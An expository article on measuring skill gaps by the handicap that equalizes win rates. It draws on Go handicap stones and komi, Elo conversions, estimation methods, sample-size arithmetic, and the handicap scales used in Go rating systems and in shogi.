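# Measuring capability gaps by the handicap needed to equalize outcomes

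## What it means to measure a gap by a handicap

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. An amateur ranked 3 dan will usually beat an amateur ranked 1 dan, which is two ranks lower. The two can still have a close game on KGS, an online Go server, because by default the server gives Black to the weaker player and lets Black start with two stones on the board. *Estimating the Handicap Effect in the Go Game* (Mori, 2016) describes the purpose of such a handicap as equalizing the players' chances of winning.

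The same handicap can also measure the gap between the players. If two stones make the game even, the players are two stones apart. Go players already read their ranks this way. Cambiaghi and Tarini (2026) explain in *Go-Go-Go* that a difference in rank is roughly the number of stones the stronger player must concede to even the chances, and that chess has no equivalent.

The *equalizing handicap* between two sides is the advantage that, when given to the weaker side, makes both sides win equally often. If draws are possible, each counts as half a win for both sides, and the equalizing handicap is the one that gives each side an average score of one half. It is measured in the units of the advantage, such as stones, points or minutes. A rulebook's handicap is only an estimate of this quantity and may be wrong. In the KGS games that Mori collected, White (the stronger player) won more often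 in games with larger handicaps, which suggests that the standard number of stones is too small when the players are far apart in strength.

The definition also applies when the sides are not human, such as chess programs or AI systems that do research tasks, as long as the contest has a clear result and somebody can vary the advantage.

### Kinds of handicap

The two extra stones are a *starting advantage*, a handicap built into the opening position, after which the ordinary rules apply. The chess equivalent is piece odds, where the stronger side begins without a pawn or a piece. Labelle (2016), in *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, calls one player "one pawn stronger" than another if the first can give up a pawn and still expect to score half. Labelle also notes that mid-19th-century chess players described strength by the odds a player needed against a master.

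A *score adjustment* is applied to the result of a game rather than to the play. Bettors on American football use one when they bet on whether a team will win by more than seven points, for example. *Predicting outcomes for games of skill by redefining what it means to win* (Moreland and Superdock, 2018) builds a rating system on this idea by redefining a win as a win by more than n points and looking for the n at which both teams have equal chances. A single final score is enough to determine who would have won at every n, whereas a Go game that began with two extra stones doesn't directly show what would have happened with three. But players who know the adjustment may play differently. A team that leads by six and needs to lead by seven has a reason to take risks that it would otherwise avoid.

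The third kind, a *resource handicap*, limits a player's time, tools, helpers, or compute (the amount of calculation a program may use). For example, a chess master might get five minutes for the whole game while the amateur gets an hour.

One system can mix different kinds of handicap. In an even game of Go, Black moves first and White receives *komi*, usually 6.5 or 7.5 points, as compensation. When two players on KGS are one rank apart, the weaker one takes Black and White's komi drops to half a point. So the smallest handicap in a system that otherwise uses extra stones is a score adjustment.

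### A model of what the handicap does

Comparing handicaps with anything else requires a common scale, usually the *Elo rating*. Arpad Elo devised this measure of playing strength so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts each player's expected score (the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw).

The formula comes from multiplying odds. If A beats B 80% of the time, or at odds of 4 to 1, and B beats C at the same odds, it is reasonable to expect A to beat C at odds of 16 to 1, or 94.1% of the time. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so each player can have a single number, and only the differences matter. On Elo's scale, a difference of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of course notes from the University at Buffalo, attributes this choice to rounding, since Elo wanted a gap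 of 200 points to mean a 75% score and the round number 400 gives 75.97%.

Now let D be the rating gap between two players and let h be the worth of the handicap in Elo points. The handicap closes part of the gap, so

P(weaker wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − h)/400)).

If the gap is 400 Elo points and there is no handicap, the weaker player wins 1 game in 11, about 9%. A handicap worth 200 points raises this to 24%, one worth 400 to 50%, and one worth 600 to 76%. In general, P is one half only if the exponent of 10 is zero, that is, if h = D. The gap therefore equals the Elo worth of the handicap that makes the game even.

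This step rests on two assumptions. The first, from the Elo model, is that the expected score depends only on the difference between the players' ratings, not on how high or low those ratings are. The Buffalo notes call this "additive invariance", and Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues (2015) warn in *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* that some games do not fit it even approximately. The second is that the handicap, h, is a shift of the same size for everyone who receives it, against every opponent.

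The second assumption is more doubtful. Labelle fitted a curve to estimates and match results for material odds in chess. On that curve, a pawn is worth about 71 Elo points between players rated around 1000 and about 230 between players rated around 2200, so "one pawn stronger" is a much larger Elo gap among masters than among beginners. Moreland and Superdock raise a similar doubt about football. Analysts often put the home team's advantage at about three points, tacitly assuming that playing at home shifts the whole distribution of results by three points. It might just as well change the distribution's shape.

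The even point for a particular pair is well defined even if h varies. It requires only that the weaker side's chances rise steadily as the handicap grows, so that they cross one half once. The handicaps need not pass the formal tests of whether they form a scale. But a variable h makes the translation into Elo unreliable, and therefore also the comparison between one pair and another.

### Why not simply count wins?

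Without a handicap, one could let the two sides play and convert the win rate into a rating gap. This works well when the sides are close. In the conversion table in the International Chess Federation's regulations (FIDE, 2023), a score of 51% corresponds to a gap of 7 points. But the gap rises from 589 points at 98% to 677 at 99%, so one more win in a hundred games moves the estimate by 88 points. For a perfect score, the regulations call the gap "necessarily indeterminate" and give 800 as a notional value. Two programs that each beat the same opponent 100–0 would have the same win rate whether they were equally strong or a thousand points apart.

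Estimates of large gaps also depend on the curve used for the conversion. In the example above, applying odds of 4 to 1 twice gave 94.1%. Labelle notes that the other common version of the Elo system, based on the normal distribution, gives 95.4%, and says he doesn't know which to use. Actual results fit neither particularly well. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* reports that in 836 games with a rating difference of exactly 400 points, the favourites scored 88.2%, while the expected score in FIDE's table is 92%.

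This disagreement disappears at an even score, because every version of the curve assigns 50% a gap of zero. A handicap brings a lopsided contest back close to an even score. Moreland and Superdock make a statistical argument for doing this with their point spreads. The estimate is most reliable at the median spread, where wins and losses are equally common, while ratings at extreme spreads depend on a few rare events because the handicapped team hardly ever wins.

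The European Go Database accepts handicap games as well as even ones in its rating system because they help keep ratings in line with players' grades. However, a handicap changes the game somewhat, so it measures the gap between the players in that changed game.

### Finding the even point

The simplest method is to play a batch of games at each of several fixed handicaps and fit a curve to the win rates. Suppose the weaker side wins 30 of 100 games with one stone, 45 of 100 with two and 65 of 100 with three. A logistic curve (the S-shaped curve of the Elo formula) fitted to these rates crosses one half at about 2.2 stones. The fraction comes from interpolation, since all the games used whole stones. The curve's slope shows how much each additional stone changes the result.

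The batches of games played at different handicaps have to involve the same players, or comparable ones, and in records of ordinary play they don't. People take large handicaps because the gap between them is large. Mori had 895,050 KGS games, and simply comparing win rates across handicaps would have suggested that extra stones help White. He used the server's rank cut-offs to avoid this problem. KGS keeps a continuous rating for every player but assigns handicaps by whole ranks, so a player who meets the weakest 1 dan and then the strongest 1 kyu (the next rank down) faces nearly identical opponents under different handicaps. The jump in White's win rate at the cut-off is therefore the effect of the handicap. Mori fitted separate curves on either side of each cut-off and found that one more step of handicap typically lowers White's chances of winning by about 30 percentage points.

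A staircase needs no plan of batches. The organizer raises the handicap by one step whenever the weaker side loses and lowers it by one step whenever the weaker side wins. If the step has size s and the weaker side wins with probability P at the current handicap, the average change per game is

s(1 − P) − sP = s(1 − 2P).

This is positive while the handicap is too small, negative when it is too large, and zero only at P = ½. The handicap therefore moves towards the even point and then fluctuates around it. The estimate is the average of the later values. Most games take place near the even point, where they are most informative.

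Larger steps bring a staircase to the equalizing handicap faster but make it fluctuate more once it gets there. Chess ratings, which also move up or down after each result, involve the same trade-off, and FIDE handles it by multiplying the changes by 40 for newcomers and by 10 for players who have reached 2400. With Go stones, the step can't be smaller than one stone. Cambiaghi and Tarini avoid this limit in a computer version of Go without turns, where a zone around the centre of the board is closed to the stronger player at the start and gradually shrinks. The zone's initial size can be any real number. If the weaker side improves during a match, the staircase lowers the handicap, and the average then mixes an earlier gap with a later one.

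Bidding lets the players set the handicap themselves. Luke McShane, the chess columnist of *The Spectator*, describes how it worked in the playoff for the 2010 US championship. A single game had to produce a winner, so Black had "draw odds", meaning that a draw counted as a win for Black. White had an hour to think. Each player bid the amount of time with which he would accept Black, and the lower bid won. Gata Kamsky got Black with 25 minutes against Yury Shulman and won the title by drawing. Deng and Qi (2009), in *Priority right auction for komi setting*, design a similar auction for komi. The pie rule, which Cauwet and colleagues analyse, has a similar effect without numbers. One player makes the opening move and the other decides whether to swap sides, so the first player does best to choose a move that leaves the position balanced.

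McShane mentions that a purist would want the moves, not skill at bidding, to decide the game. A more serious problem for measurement is that players in all of these schemes bid for a *role*, so the winning bid makes the two roles equally attractive but doesn't make the two players equally strong. If a professional and a beginner bid for komi, they might settle on a fair komi, and the professional would then win with either colour. Deng and Qi therefore assume players of equal strength. In *Komi pie*, the forum contributor ez4u makes the same distinction in reply to a suggestion that weaker amateurs might need their own komi, saying that komi compensates for moving first, while a handicap compensates for a difference in strength.

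If the roles were instead fixed, so that the weaker player always received the handicap, and both sides named the number of stones they considered fair, the weaker player would have reason to ask for nine and the stronger to offer none. Bids are honest when the bidder might end up on either side, and in a contest between unequal players only an outsider is in that position. Sports bettors are such outsiders, since they can bet on either team. Moreland and Superdock observe that the median point spread is popular with bookmakers because it tends to attract equal numbers of bets on both teams. The line bettors settle on estimates the gap between the teams, though it measures what bettors believe and not what would happen over many games.

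### How many games it takes

Except in the case of bidding, the even point is estimated from game results, so it has sampling error. Suppose the sides play 100 decisive games at some handicap and each wins 50. For n independent games with a true win rate p, the standard error of the observed rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.25/100), or 5 percentage points. A score of 55% corresponds to a gap of 35 Elo points by the formula above (FIDE's table has 36), so the standard error of the measured gap is about 35 Elo points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from a win rate of 40% to 60%, or about 70 Elo points either way. Halving these errors takes 400 games. The precision from 100 games is still decent for Go, because if a step of handicap moves the win rate by 30 percentage points, as in Mori's data, the standard error is a sixth of a step.

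The same calculation shows that the estimate of the gap becomes less precise as the score becomes more lopsided. For n games at a score of p, the standard error in Elo is roughly 174/√(np(1 − p)). Over 100 games, that is 35 points at an even score, 124 at 98% and 175 at 99%. If the weaker side loses all 100 games, the result gives a lower bound on the gap of about 600 points, at 95% confidence, but no upper bound.

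Exhibition matches are usually much shorter than this. In July 2026 the Go professional Shin Jinseo beat the program KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone start, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). The 95% interval for Shin's true win rate, p, runs from roughly 9% to 99%. At the lower end, the chance of winning two or more of three games would be only 2.5%, so 3p² − 2p³ = 0.025 and p ≈ 0.09. At the upper end, the chance of winning two or fewer would be 2.5%, so p³ = 0.975 and p ≈ 0.99. The result is therefore compatible with anything from a deficit of about 390 Elo points to a lead of about 830 at that handicap. Even a 3–0 sweep would not rule out an evenly balanced contest, since a given side would sweep such a contest an eighth of the time. Ruling it out by the same test would take six straight wins.

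## Go: handicap stones between ranked players

Amateur ranks in Go form a single ladder. Beginners start at around 30 kyu and work down to 1 kyu as they improve, then up from 1 dan to 7 dan or a little beyond. Professionals have separate dan ranks, written 1p to 9p. In amateur games, the weaker player gets one handicap stone for each rank of difference, so a 3 kyu gets four stones against a 2 dan, who is four ranks higher.

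The board is a 19-by-19 grid, and a player's score is mostly the number of empty points their stones surround. Black places the handicap stones before play, traditionally on marked points near the corners, along the sides and in the centre, and White then moves first. When the players are one rank apart, the weaker player takes Black without komi, and players call this a one-stone handicap even though Black places no stones beforehand.

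### Calibrating the rule

The professional version of the rule is older and has steps smaller than one stone. Before komi existed, Japanese professionals used the first move as a small handicap by letting the weaker player take Black, who moves first, more often. Players of equal rank alternated colours. A player one rank lower took Black in two games out of three, and a player two ranks lower always took Black. A player five ranks lower received two stones, and a player eight ranks lower, the full gap between 1 dan and 9 dan, received three.

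In the ten-game matches of the mid-20th century, a player who fell four games behind moved to the next larger handicap. After Go Seigen took a 5–1 lead over Kitani Minoru in their match of 1939–41, Kitani took Black in two games out of three. This is a staircase procedure that changes the handicap only after a four-game lead. The handicap still changes rather easily, because even between two exactly equal players, there is a 45% chance that one gets four games ahead at some point in ten games.

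In *Revised European go ratings*, an amateur forum discussion, Pio2001 reported that some French players found the full handicap too generous to the weaker player. The Dutch player Dave de Vos replied that the weaker player should then be promoted until results are about even at a smaller handicap, and asked whether this wasn't the foundation of Go ranks. HermanHiddema noted that nobody knows the exact relation between ranks, which are measured in handicap stones, and ratings, which are used to predict chances of winning.

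According to Pratesi's *The Go Ranking System of Arpad Elo*, the East German Go commission adopted Elo ratings in 1989, using the chess curve, and found that the existing Go ranks fitted best when spaced 100 points apart. On that curve, a player one rank stronger than their opponent wins about 64% of even games.

### The missing half stone

The traditional handicap has a flaw that can be shown without data. Suppose a game between equals is fair when White gets a komi of k points. The first move is then worth k points to Black. If Black passes, White moves first and has the k-point advantage instead. Passing therefore loses Black 2k points, so a free move is worth v = 2k, or 13 points at the Japanese komi of 6.5.

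Now let Black put down one stone, with White to play. This is an ordinary game after Black's first move, in which Black is ahead by k, or half of v. Every further handicap stone amounts to White passing once more and adds a full v. With n stones and no komi, Black's lead is

½v + (n − 1)v = (n − ½)v.

A handicap of n stones is worth only n − ½ free moves, so the weaker player always gets half a move too little. antti (2020) points out in *Table*, a blog post on the values of handicap stones, that the traditional steps therefore can't be added together. If A can give B one stone and B can give C one stone, both with even results, each gap is 6.5 points, so A is 13 points better than C. But two stones give C 19.5 points.

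The Go server Pandanet used to give Black one handicap stone per rank of difference, but found that this slightly favoured White. It now divides each rank into halves and uses komi (points added to one player's score) to make up the missing half stone. The table below shows Black's lead under both systems, counting a free move as 13 points.

| Gap in ranks | Full compensation | Traditional handicap | Black's lead | Pandanet's handicap | Black's lead |
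|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | no komi | 6.5 | White gives 5.5 points | 12 |
| 2 | 26 | 2 stones | 19.5 | 2 stones and 5.5 points | 25 |
| 3 | 39 | 3 stones | 32.5 | 3 stones and 5.5 points | 38 |
| 9 | 117 | 9 stones | 110.5 | 9 stones and 5.5 points | 116 |

Pandanet's handicaps are one point short at every size, a small fraction of a rank. For a gap of one and a half ranks, Black takes two stones and gives White half a point.

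### What a stone is worth in points

In the derivation, a stone is worth twice the fair komi, so estimates of its value have changed with komi. In 1960 Robert Ryder, a Bell Labs researcher who later ran the American Go Association's ratings, proposed a rating system based on game scores. Pratesi's *The Go Ranking System of Robert Ryder* explains that Black could expect a draw when rated below White by 10 points per handicap stone, minus 5 points because White moved first. The gap for n stones is 10(n − ½) points, so Ryder's system already contained the half-stone correction, with a stone worth 10 points and a komi of 5.

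Professional results suggest a higher value. In the thread *Correct handicap, winning probabilities and komi*, begun by Ootakamoku (2011), a contributor called Laman counted games in a database of professional records. Black won 55.1% of games with a komi of 4.5, 52.9% with 5.5 and 50.4% with 6.5. If the trend continues, fair komi is a little above 6.5 and a stone is worth a little more than 13 points.

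antti took a different route and looked for the komi at which the program KataGo rated each handicap position as even. Dividing the results by n − ½ gives the value of one free move.

| Stones | Fair komi (points) | Points per free move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.5 | 14.3 |
| 3 | 35 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 51.5 | 14.7 |
| 5 | 64 | 14.2 |
| 6 | 79.5 | 14.5 |
| 7 | 92 | 14.2 |
| 8 | 108 | 14.4 |
| 9 | 122.5 | 14.4 |

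The values in the last column are nearly constant, which is good support for the half-stone formula. Dividing by n instead gives values that rise from 10.8 points at two stones to 13.6 at nine. Individual stones still differ in value, with the fourth adding 16.5 points and the fifth only 12.5. antti suspects that a stone in the centre is worth less than one on the side.

The figures at the bottom of the table may be less reliable. A commenter, yakago, believed that KataGo had trained little or not at all on games with five or more stones. KataGo's evaluations were also inconsistent. It estimated Black's lead with nine stones at 110.7 points, but still favored Black when antti gave White a komi of 110. The 122.5 in the table is the komi at which it no longer favored Black. Another commenter cited Haruyama and Nagahara's 1969 book *Basic Techniques of Go*, which put nine stones at about 140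 points based on play between professionals. That would be 16.5 points per free move.

### Three rating formulas

A rating system that accepts handicap games needs a formula for the stronger player's chance of winning an even game and for how much each stone changes that chance. The European Go Federation (EGF), the American Go Association (AGA) and KGS use different formulas. In the table, D is the gap between the players.

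| | EGF, until 2021 | AGA program, test file | KGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker player's chance | 1/(1 + e^(D/a)), D in rating points, 100 per rank | normal curve with a spread of 1.04 ranks | 1/(1 + e^(kD)), D in ranks |
| Worth of n stones (n ≥ 2), no komi | n − ½ ranks | n ranks | n ranks, adjusted for komi |
| Change with strength | a falls from 200 at 20 kyu to 70 at 7 dan | none | k rises from about 0.85 to 1.30 |
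| Stronger player's win rate at one rank | 62% to 81% | 83% | 70% to 79% |
| One rank in Elo | 87 to 248 | about 270 | 148 to 226 |

The EGF column comes from the European Go Database and omits a small correction that counters falling ratings. Only the EGF's formula explicitly subtracts the half stone.

The AGA column follows Waldron (2010), in *test-game.cpp*, a test file for the AGA's rating program. It counts a game without komi as half a rank but two stones as two full ranks, so the half-stone error is absent at one stone but present at two. It also counts each point of komi as a tenth of a rank, which matches Ryder's 10 points per stone. An older, more detailed version, still in the file but disabled, uses 0.0757 ranks per point, or 13.2 points per rank. In that version the spread also grows with the handicap, from 1.14 ranks at two stones to 1.44 at nine. If a mismatch of one rank remained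 after the handicap, the favored side would then have an 81% chance of winning at two stones and a 76% chance at nine.

KGS's *Rating System Math* gives the formula and states that k changes with the players' strength, but it doesn't give the values of k. Labelle's *Elo Win Probability Calculator* lists KGS's setting as 148 Elo points per rank between 30 and 5 kyu and 226 from 2 dan up. Multiplying the exponent in KGS's formula by 400/ln 10, or 173.7, gives the Elo difference, so these settings correspond to k = 0.85 and k = 1.30.

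For two weaker players one rank apart, the stronger one wins

1 / (1 + e^(−0.85)) = 70%

of even games, and for two strong players the figure is

1 / (1 + e^(−1.30)) = 79%.

When two players are two ranks apart, the better player wins 85% of even games in the weaker pair and 93% in the stronger pair. The same number of handicap stones equalizes both games, but the Elo gap is about 50% larger in the stronger pair.

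### Why a stone is worth more among strong players

The European Go Database explains the difference by saying that stronger players "play more consistently than the weaker ones". If one rank shifts the average result by 14 points and results are normally distributed, a 70% win rate implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, and a 79% win rate implies about 18. A kyu player can lose 27 points in one misread fight, so a 14-point lead gives little protection.

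The gap between adjacent ranks widens with strength much more steeply in European tournament results than in KGS's constants. *Analysis on pro game winning probabilities* (Ootakamoku, 2013) puts the win rate against an opponent two ranks weaker at 60% for a 9 kyu, 66.7% for a 1 dan, 77.4% for a 4 dan and 92.5% for a 7 dan. These rates correspond to about 35 Elo points per rank for the 9 kyu and 218 for the 7 dan.

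Part of the rise is probably an artefact of the pairings. Most European tournaments use the McMahon system, in which players start with a score based on their rank and then meet opponents on the same score. HermanHiddema noted in reply to Ootakamoku that a 2 kyu typically meets a 1 dan after winning two more games than the 1 dan has. The 2 kyu is probably better than most 2 kyus, and the 1 dan worse than most 1 dans, so the true gap is smaller than two ranks and the win rate is closer to 50%. Above 3 dan the effect mostly vanishes, because the top group starts on the same score regardless of rank.

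Ootakamoku's other estimate avoids this problem by using pairs of strong KGS players who had met several times at different handicaps. It gives 80.7% for one stone and 92.5% for two, close to the tournament figures for 7 dans. The high value for top players therefore looks reliable, but the value for kyu players is much less certain. Pandanet's point changes for mismatched games would balance out if the stronger player won 58% of games at a one-rank difference, or about 56 Elo points, though nothing on Pandanet's page suggests that it fitted these numbers to results.

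Labelle considers the AGA's constant of about 270 "clearly too much for weak players" and thinks the EGF's curve understates the change with strength. Pratesi concludes more generally that a stone is a larger unit for stronger players than for weaker ones. The same three-stone gap therefore corresponds to different win rates in even games between kyu players and between high dans.

### Win rates in actual handicap games

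If the half-stone derivation is right, White should win more than half of traditional handicap games. When the players are two ranks apart and Black gets two stones, White is still half a rank ahead. With k = 1.30, KGS's formula then gives White a winning probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.65)), or 66%. Ootakamoku found that White won 64.9% of 870 games of this kind between strong dan players on KGS.

The Online Go Server (OGS) has far more data. OGS's *2020 Rating and rank tweaks and analysis* (2020) uses 9.08 million games between players with reasonably settled ranks and appropriate handicaps. With ranks based only on full-size boards, Black won 49.2% of even games, 43.9% with one stone, 43.9% with two and 45.0% with three. OGS expected White to be ahead, since Black gets only one stone per full rank, so it checked whether Black's win rate stayed flat as the handicap grew. If a rank were worth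 more or less than one stone, the error would add up with each extra stone and the win rate would rise or fall.

In a few groups of handicap games, Black won well over half. Among players of 6 dan and above, Black won 35 of 50 games with two stones and 20 of 26 with three, though a few unusual pairs of players could account for these results. On the small 9×9 board, Black won 66% of 1,206 games with three stones, so OGS concluded that its small-board handicaps needed rethinking.

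If the missing half stone is the only reason Black wins 43.9% of games, a whole stone on OGS is worth 85 Elo points, well below both KGS values. Labelle warns that rating errors lower such estimates, because some players listed as a rank apart are not actually a rank apart in strength.

The best test of the stone scale came from a complaint about the EGF's formula for winning odds. De Vos's opening post in *Revised European go ratings* reported that, across almost 900,000 European tournament games, the formula gave the stronger player roughly twice the odds that the results supported. In de Vos's later example (2017), the formula gave a player rated 2100, or 1 dan, a 71% chance of beating a player rated 2000, but the stronger player actually won about 60% of games.

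One would expect such an error to ruin the ranks, but the handicap games hardly showed it. There were almost 100,000 of them, by de Vos's count. When the number of stones matched the rating gap by the rule

stones = ½ + (rating difference)/100,

the win rate came out close to 50% at all levels, though the data were noisy and thin for badly mismatched games. In the middle kyu ranks, where handicap games are most common, the 100 points per stone were right to within about 10.

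De Vos argues that the scale never really depended on the formula. Newcomers enter with the rank they declare, and a player who declares a rank at least two higher than before gets a new rating to match. These declared ranks come largely from informal handicap games in clubs, so they keep adding information about the even point to a system whose win-rate curve is wrong. This seems to explain convincingly why a handicap scale can stay accurate despite a bad curve, but it also means that the good fit isn't independent evidence for the rating formula.

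De Vos replaced the curve with one fitted to observed results, and other players objected. A player called yoyoma argued that improving players win more than their ratings predict even when the formula is correct. In *New EGF algorithm implemented*, another critic showed that if a fifth of supposedly unequal opponents are in fact equal, a true win rate of 12.5% for the weaker side looks like 20%. The same critic later simulated the ordinary random drift of ratings and found its effect on the curve negligible, but that result does not address players who are underrated for years.

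The EGF adopted the revision in April 2021. According to the announcement, which appears in *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020* (jlt and gennan), the change raised the ratings of most players around 1 dan by 60 to 100 points and those of some kyu players by up to 140. The formula still counts a handicap of H stones as 100(H − ½) points.

Tournaments do not always try to equalize the game. The AGA (2009) rules set the default handicap in McMahon tournaments at one stone fewer than the rating gap, and most French handicap games follow the same custom. France also derives ranks from ratings alone and rarely allows players to promote themselves. De Vos guessed that the value of a stone in France may have grown to 115 rating points near 1 kyu. Five stones would then correspond to a gap of 518 points, compared with 450 in the EGF's formula. There are too few French handicap games to check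 this.

### Do large handicaps add up?

The point value of a handicap grows roughly in proportion to the number of stones, if KataGo's values are anywhere near correct. Nine stones may still not equal nine ranks, and KGS's documentation says that beyond a few stones there is "probably not a strictly linear relationship" between handicap and difference in rank.

Ootakamoku estimated the worth of each handicap by fitting it to the results of strong KGS players. With about 19,000 games, three and four stones both came out at 2.6 ranks, five at 4.5 and six at 6.0. It seems unlikely that a fourth stone is worth nothing. Ootakamoku had fixed the values for one and two stones in advance and complained that the fitting program kept getting stuck on poor solutions, so the uneven steps are probably due more to the method than to Go.

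The largest handicaps may not fully offset the difference in rank, since OGS mentions a dip in Black's results at nine stones. De Vos found no such pattern in the European games, but large handicaps were rare there. Stones and ranks seem to match well up to about four stones, but nobody has established how well they match beyond that.

De Vos's revised system (2017) nevertheless gives full weight to games at every handicap, because handicap games help calibrate the distance between players many ranks apart. Without a handicap, games between such players are too one-sided to be very informative.

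### Professional ranks

The stone-per-rank rule does not apply between professional ranks. The European Go Database sets 1p equal to 7 dan, at 2700 points, and places each further professional rank only 30 points higher, which puts 9p at 2940. At 100 points per stone, one professional rank equals 0.3 stones. GoBase's *introduction to the elo rating system* proposed a narrower range, with 9p about 200 points above 1p.

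The EGF's scale agrees with the old Japanese ranking system once you subtract half a stone from the Japanese handicap. A 1 dan received three stones against a 9 dan, which is 2.5 free moves for eight ranks, or 0.31 per rank. On the EGF's scale, the same gap is 2.4 stones.

The steps between professional ranks are small because only two or three stones separate new professionals from the best players, and nine ranks span that distance. Nothing forces the steps to stay equal, since modern professionals play each other without handicaps, earn promotion through wins and titles, and keep their rank when they get weaker. Bill Spight wrote in the thread begun by Ootakamoku that one rank per stone is "decidedly not true for pro games" and that the relation has changed over time. Strong amateur ranks show some of this compression too, since the Australian Go Association's *aga rating system* puts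 6 dan and 7 dan less than a stone apart.

A one-stone difference in strength can still matter in results. Ootakamoku searched a collection of 60,000 games for pairs of professionals who had played each other at different handicaps, including older games in which the players alternated Black without komi. A player one stone stronger won an estimated 85.8% of even games, which is about 310 Elo points per stone. The first attempt had given 95.6%, inflating the Elo value of a stone by about 70%, because the program wrongly assumed that White moved first in the old games without komi.

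Labelle reached a similar figure, 302 Elo points, by a method described on the page as "bold extrapolation". It assumes that a stone is worth 14 points and that each point of komi changes Black's win rate by 3.1 percentage points, a figure taken from game statistics. The same calculation with Laman's counts for komi of 4.5 and 6.5 gives about 230, so the professional value is uncertain by a quarter or more. At 300 Elo points per stone, one professional rank is worth about 90, and the higher-ranked player should win 63% of even games. Among weak amateurs on KGS, a player who is a full stone stronger wins 70%.

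## Shogi: removing pieces from the stronger side

Shogi, or Japanese chess, also has kyu and dan ranks, with a standard handicap for each difference in rank. Each player starts with 20 pieces on a nine-by-nine board and tries to trap the opposing king. The main difference from Western chess is that a captured piece changes sides, and the captor can later use a turn to place it on almost any empty square. In a handicap game, the stronger player removes pieces before play starts, and neither player can bring those back.

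A lead in material counts for less in shogi than in chess. A chess player who is a piece ahead can exchange the other pieces until the extra one decides the game. In shogi, exchanged pieces go into the players' hands and can return to the board, so the stronger player can keep the game complicated.

### The ladder and its rank table

With the smallest handicap, the stronger player keeps every piece, but the weaker player always moves first. Players normally toss pawns to decide this. At every larger handicap, the stronger player moves first but plays without one or more pieces. The smallest of these handicaps removes one lance, a piece that moves only straight forward. The rook and the bishop are the two strongest pieces, and each side has one of each.

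| Handicap | Missing pieces | Gap in ranks, current table | Gap in ranks, earlier table |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move | none | 1 | – |
| Lance | left lance | 2 | 1 |
| Bishop | bishop | 3 | 2 |
| Rook | rook | 4 | 3 |
| Rook and lance | rook, left lance | 5 | 4 |
| Two pieces | rook, bishop | 6–7 | 5 |
| Four pieces | rook, bishop, both lances | 8–9 | 7 |
| Six pieces | rook, bishop, both lances, both knights | 10 or more | 9 |

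The Japan Shogi Association uses the current table for amateurs at its Tokyo headquarters, and Lichess' *What are the differences of Chess and Shogi?* gives the same table. The earlier table also had a three-piece handicap for a gap of six ranks and a five-piece handicap for a gap of eight. Teachers playing beginners remove eight or ten pieces, or everything except the king.

The ladder seems to come from professional custom and teaching, not from statistics. Professionals, including the very best, used to play each other at handicaps regularly. In the 1956 Osho title match, Kozo Masuda won three even games against Yasuharu Oyama, who held the Meijin title, the most prestigious in shogi. The rules then required Masuda to play the next game without a lance. This is another staircase that changes the handicap on weak evidence, since one of two equal players will win the first three games a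 quarter of the time. In shogi clubs, an instructor or whoever is in charge looks at the players' skills and decides which pieces come off (Nakakura, 2017, *Five Good Reasons for “Koma ochi”*).

### What the pieces are worth in rating points

Go defines the gap between ranks by the handicap, but shogi doesn't, so someone has to measure how many ranks a missing bishop makes up for.

The Federation of European Shogi Associations (FESA) needs these values because it rates handicap games. FESA's *Elo System* assigns each handicap a value in grades (ranks) and each grade a range of Elo ratings. For example, a player rated 2240 is at the bottom of 5 dan. A missing bishop is worth 1.5 grades, which lowers this player to 3.5 dan, halfway between the bottom of 3 dan (1920) and the bottom of 4 dan (2080). That is a rating of 2000, so the bishop is worth 240 points. The table applies the same calculation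 to three players, each at the bottom of a grade.

| Handicap | Worth in grades | Elo worth, 5 kyu gives | Elo worth, 1 dan gives | Elo worth, 5 dan gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First move | 0.2 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
| Lance | 0.6 | 48 | 72 | 96 |
| Bishop | 1.5 | 120 | 170 | 240 |
| Rook | 2.1 | 168 | 230 | 332 |
| Rook and lance | 2.7 | 216 | 290 | 404 |
| Two pieces | 3.6 | 288 | 368 | 512 |
| Four pieces | 5.0 | 400 | 480 | 680 |
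| Five pieces | 6.5 | 520 | 600 | 830 |
| Six pieces | 8.0 | 640 | 720 | 960 |

The values grow with the giver's strength because FESA's grades get wider, from 80 points in the lower kyu ranks to 160 or more from 3 dan up. An older version of the system gave each handicap the same number of points at every level, from 100 for a lance to 1,000 for six pieces. In *Shogi rating and ELO*, Skalný (2009) asked a mailing list how to rate handicap games in a Slovak club. The reply from Larry Kaufman, an American amateur 5 dan, included the reason for the change: an extra piece might not mean much between beginners but is a big advantage in high-level play. It is plausible that handicaps matter more between stronger players, and the same is true of Go stones. But the table isn't evidence for the exact rate of growth, which follows from the grade widths FESA chose.

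The relative sizes of the handicaps have a similar weakness. According to Kaufman, in professional play before the Second World War a lance counted for 2 ranks, a bishop for 5, a rook for 7, a rook and lance for 9 and two pieces for 12. FESA's values for these five handicaps are exactly 0.3 times those numbers. A fit to game results would be very unlikely to match so exactly, so FESA seems to have kept the prewar proportions and used results, at most, to set the overall scale.

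George Fernandez wrote in the same thread that American clubs had rated handicap games for more than 25 years, and that Kaufman, the ratings chairman Asle Olufsen and others had watched the results and slightly adjusted the suggested handicaps. But neither Fernandez nor FESA's rules give win rates, so an outsider can't tell how closely the values fit the results.

### How far the official table is from even

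If FESA's values are roughly right, the official handicaps are much too small. In the Japan Shogi Association's table, the handicap for a gap of two ranks is a lance, which FESA counts as 0.6 grades. A 5 dan who gives a lance to a 3 dan is therefore still 224 Elo points ahead and should win 78% of the games. For a gap of seven ranks, the handicap is two pieces, which makes up for only 3.6 ranks, and the 5 dan should win 89%. Kaufman explained FESA's low values by saying that "experience shows that the official handicaps are not enough to equalize the chances".

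The official handicaps were closer to giving both players equal chances before the revision. The earlier table gave a lance at a gap of one rank, where the 5 dan would win 59% of games, and two pieces at a gap of five, where they would win 72%. The New York Shogi Club bases its handicaps on rating differences instead of ranks. Kaufman expected the stronger player to still win "maybe around 60% or more" of games at the club's suggested handicaps.

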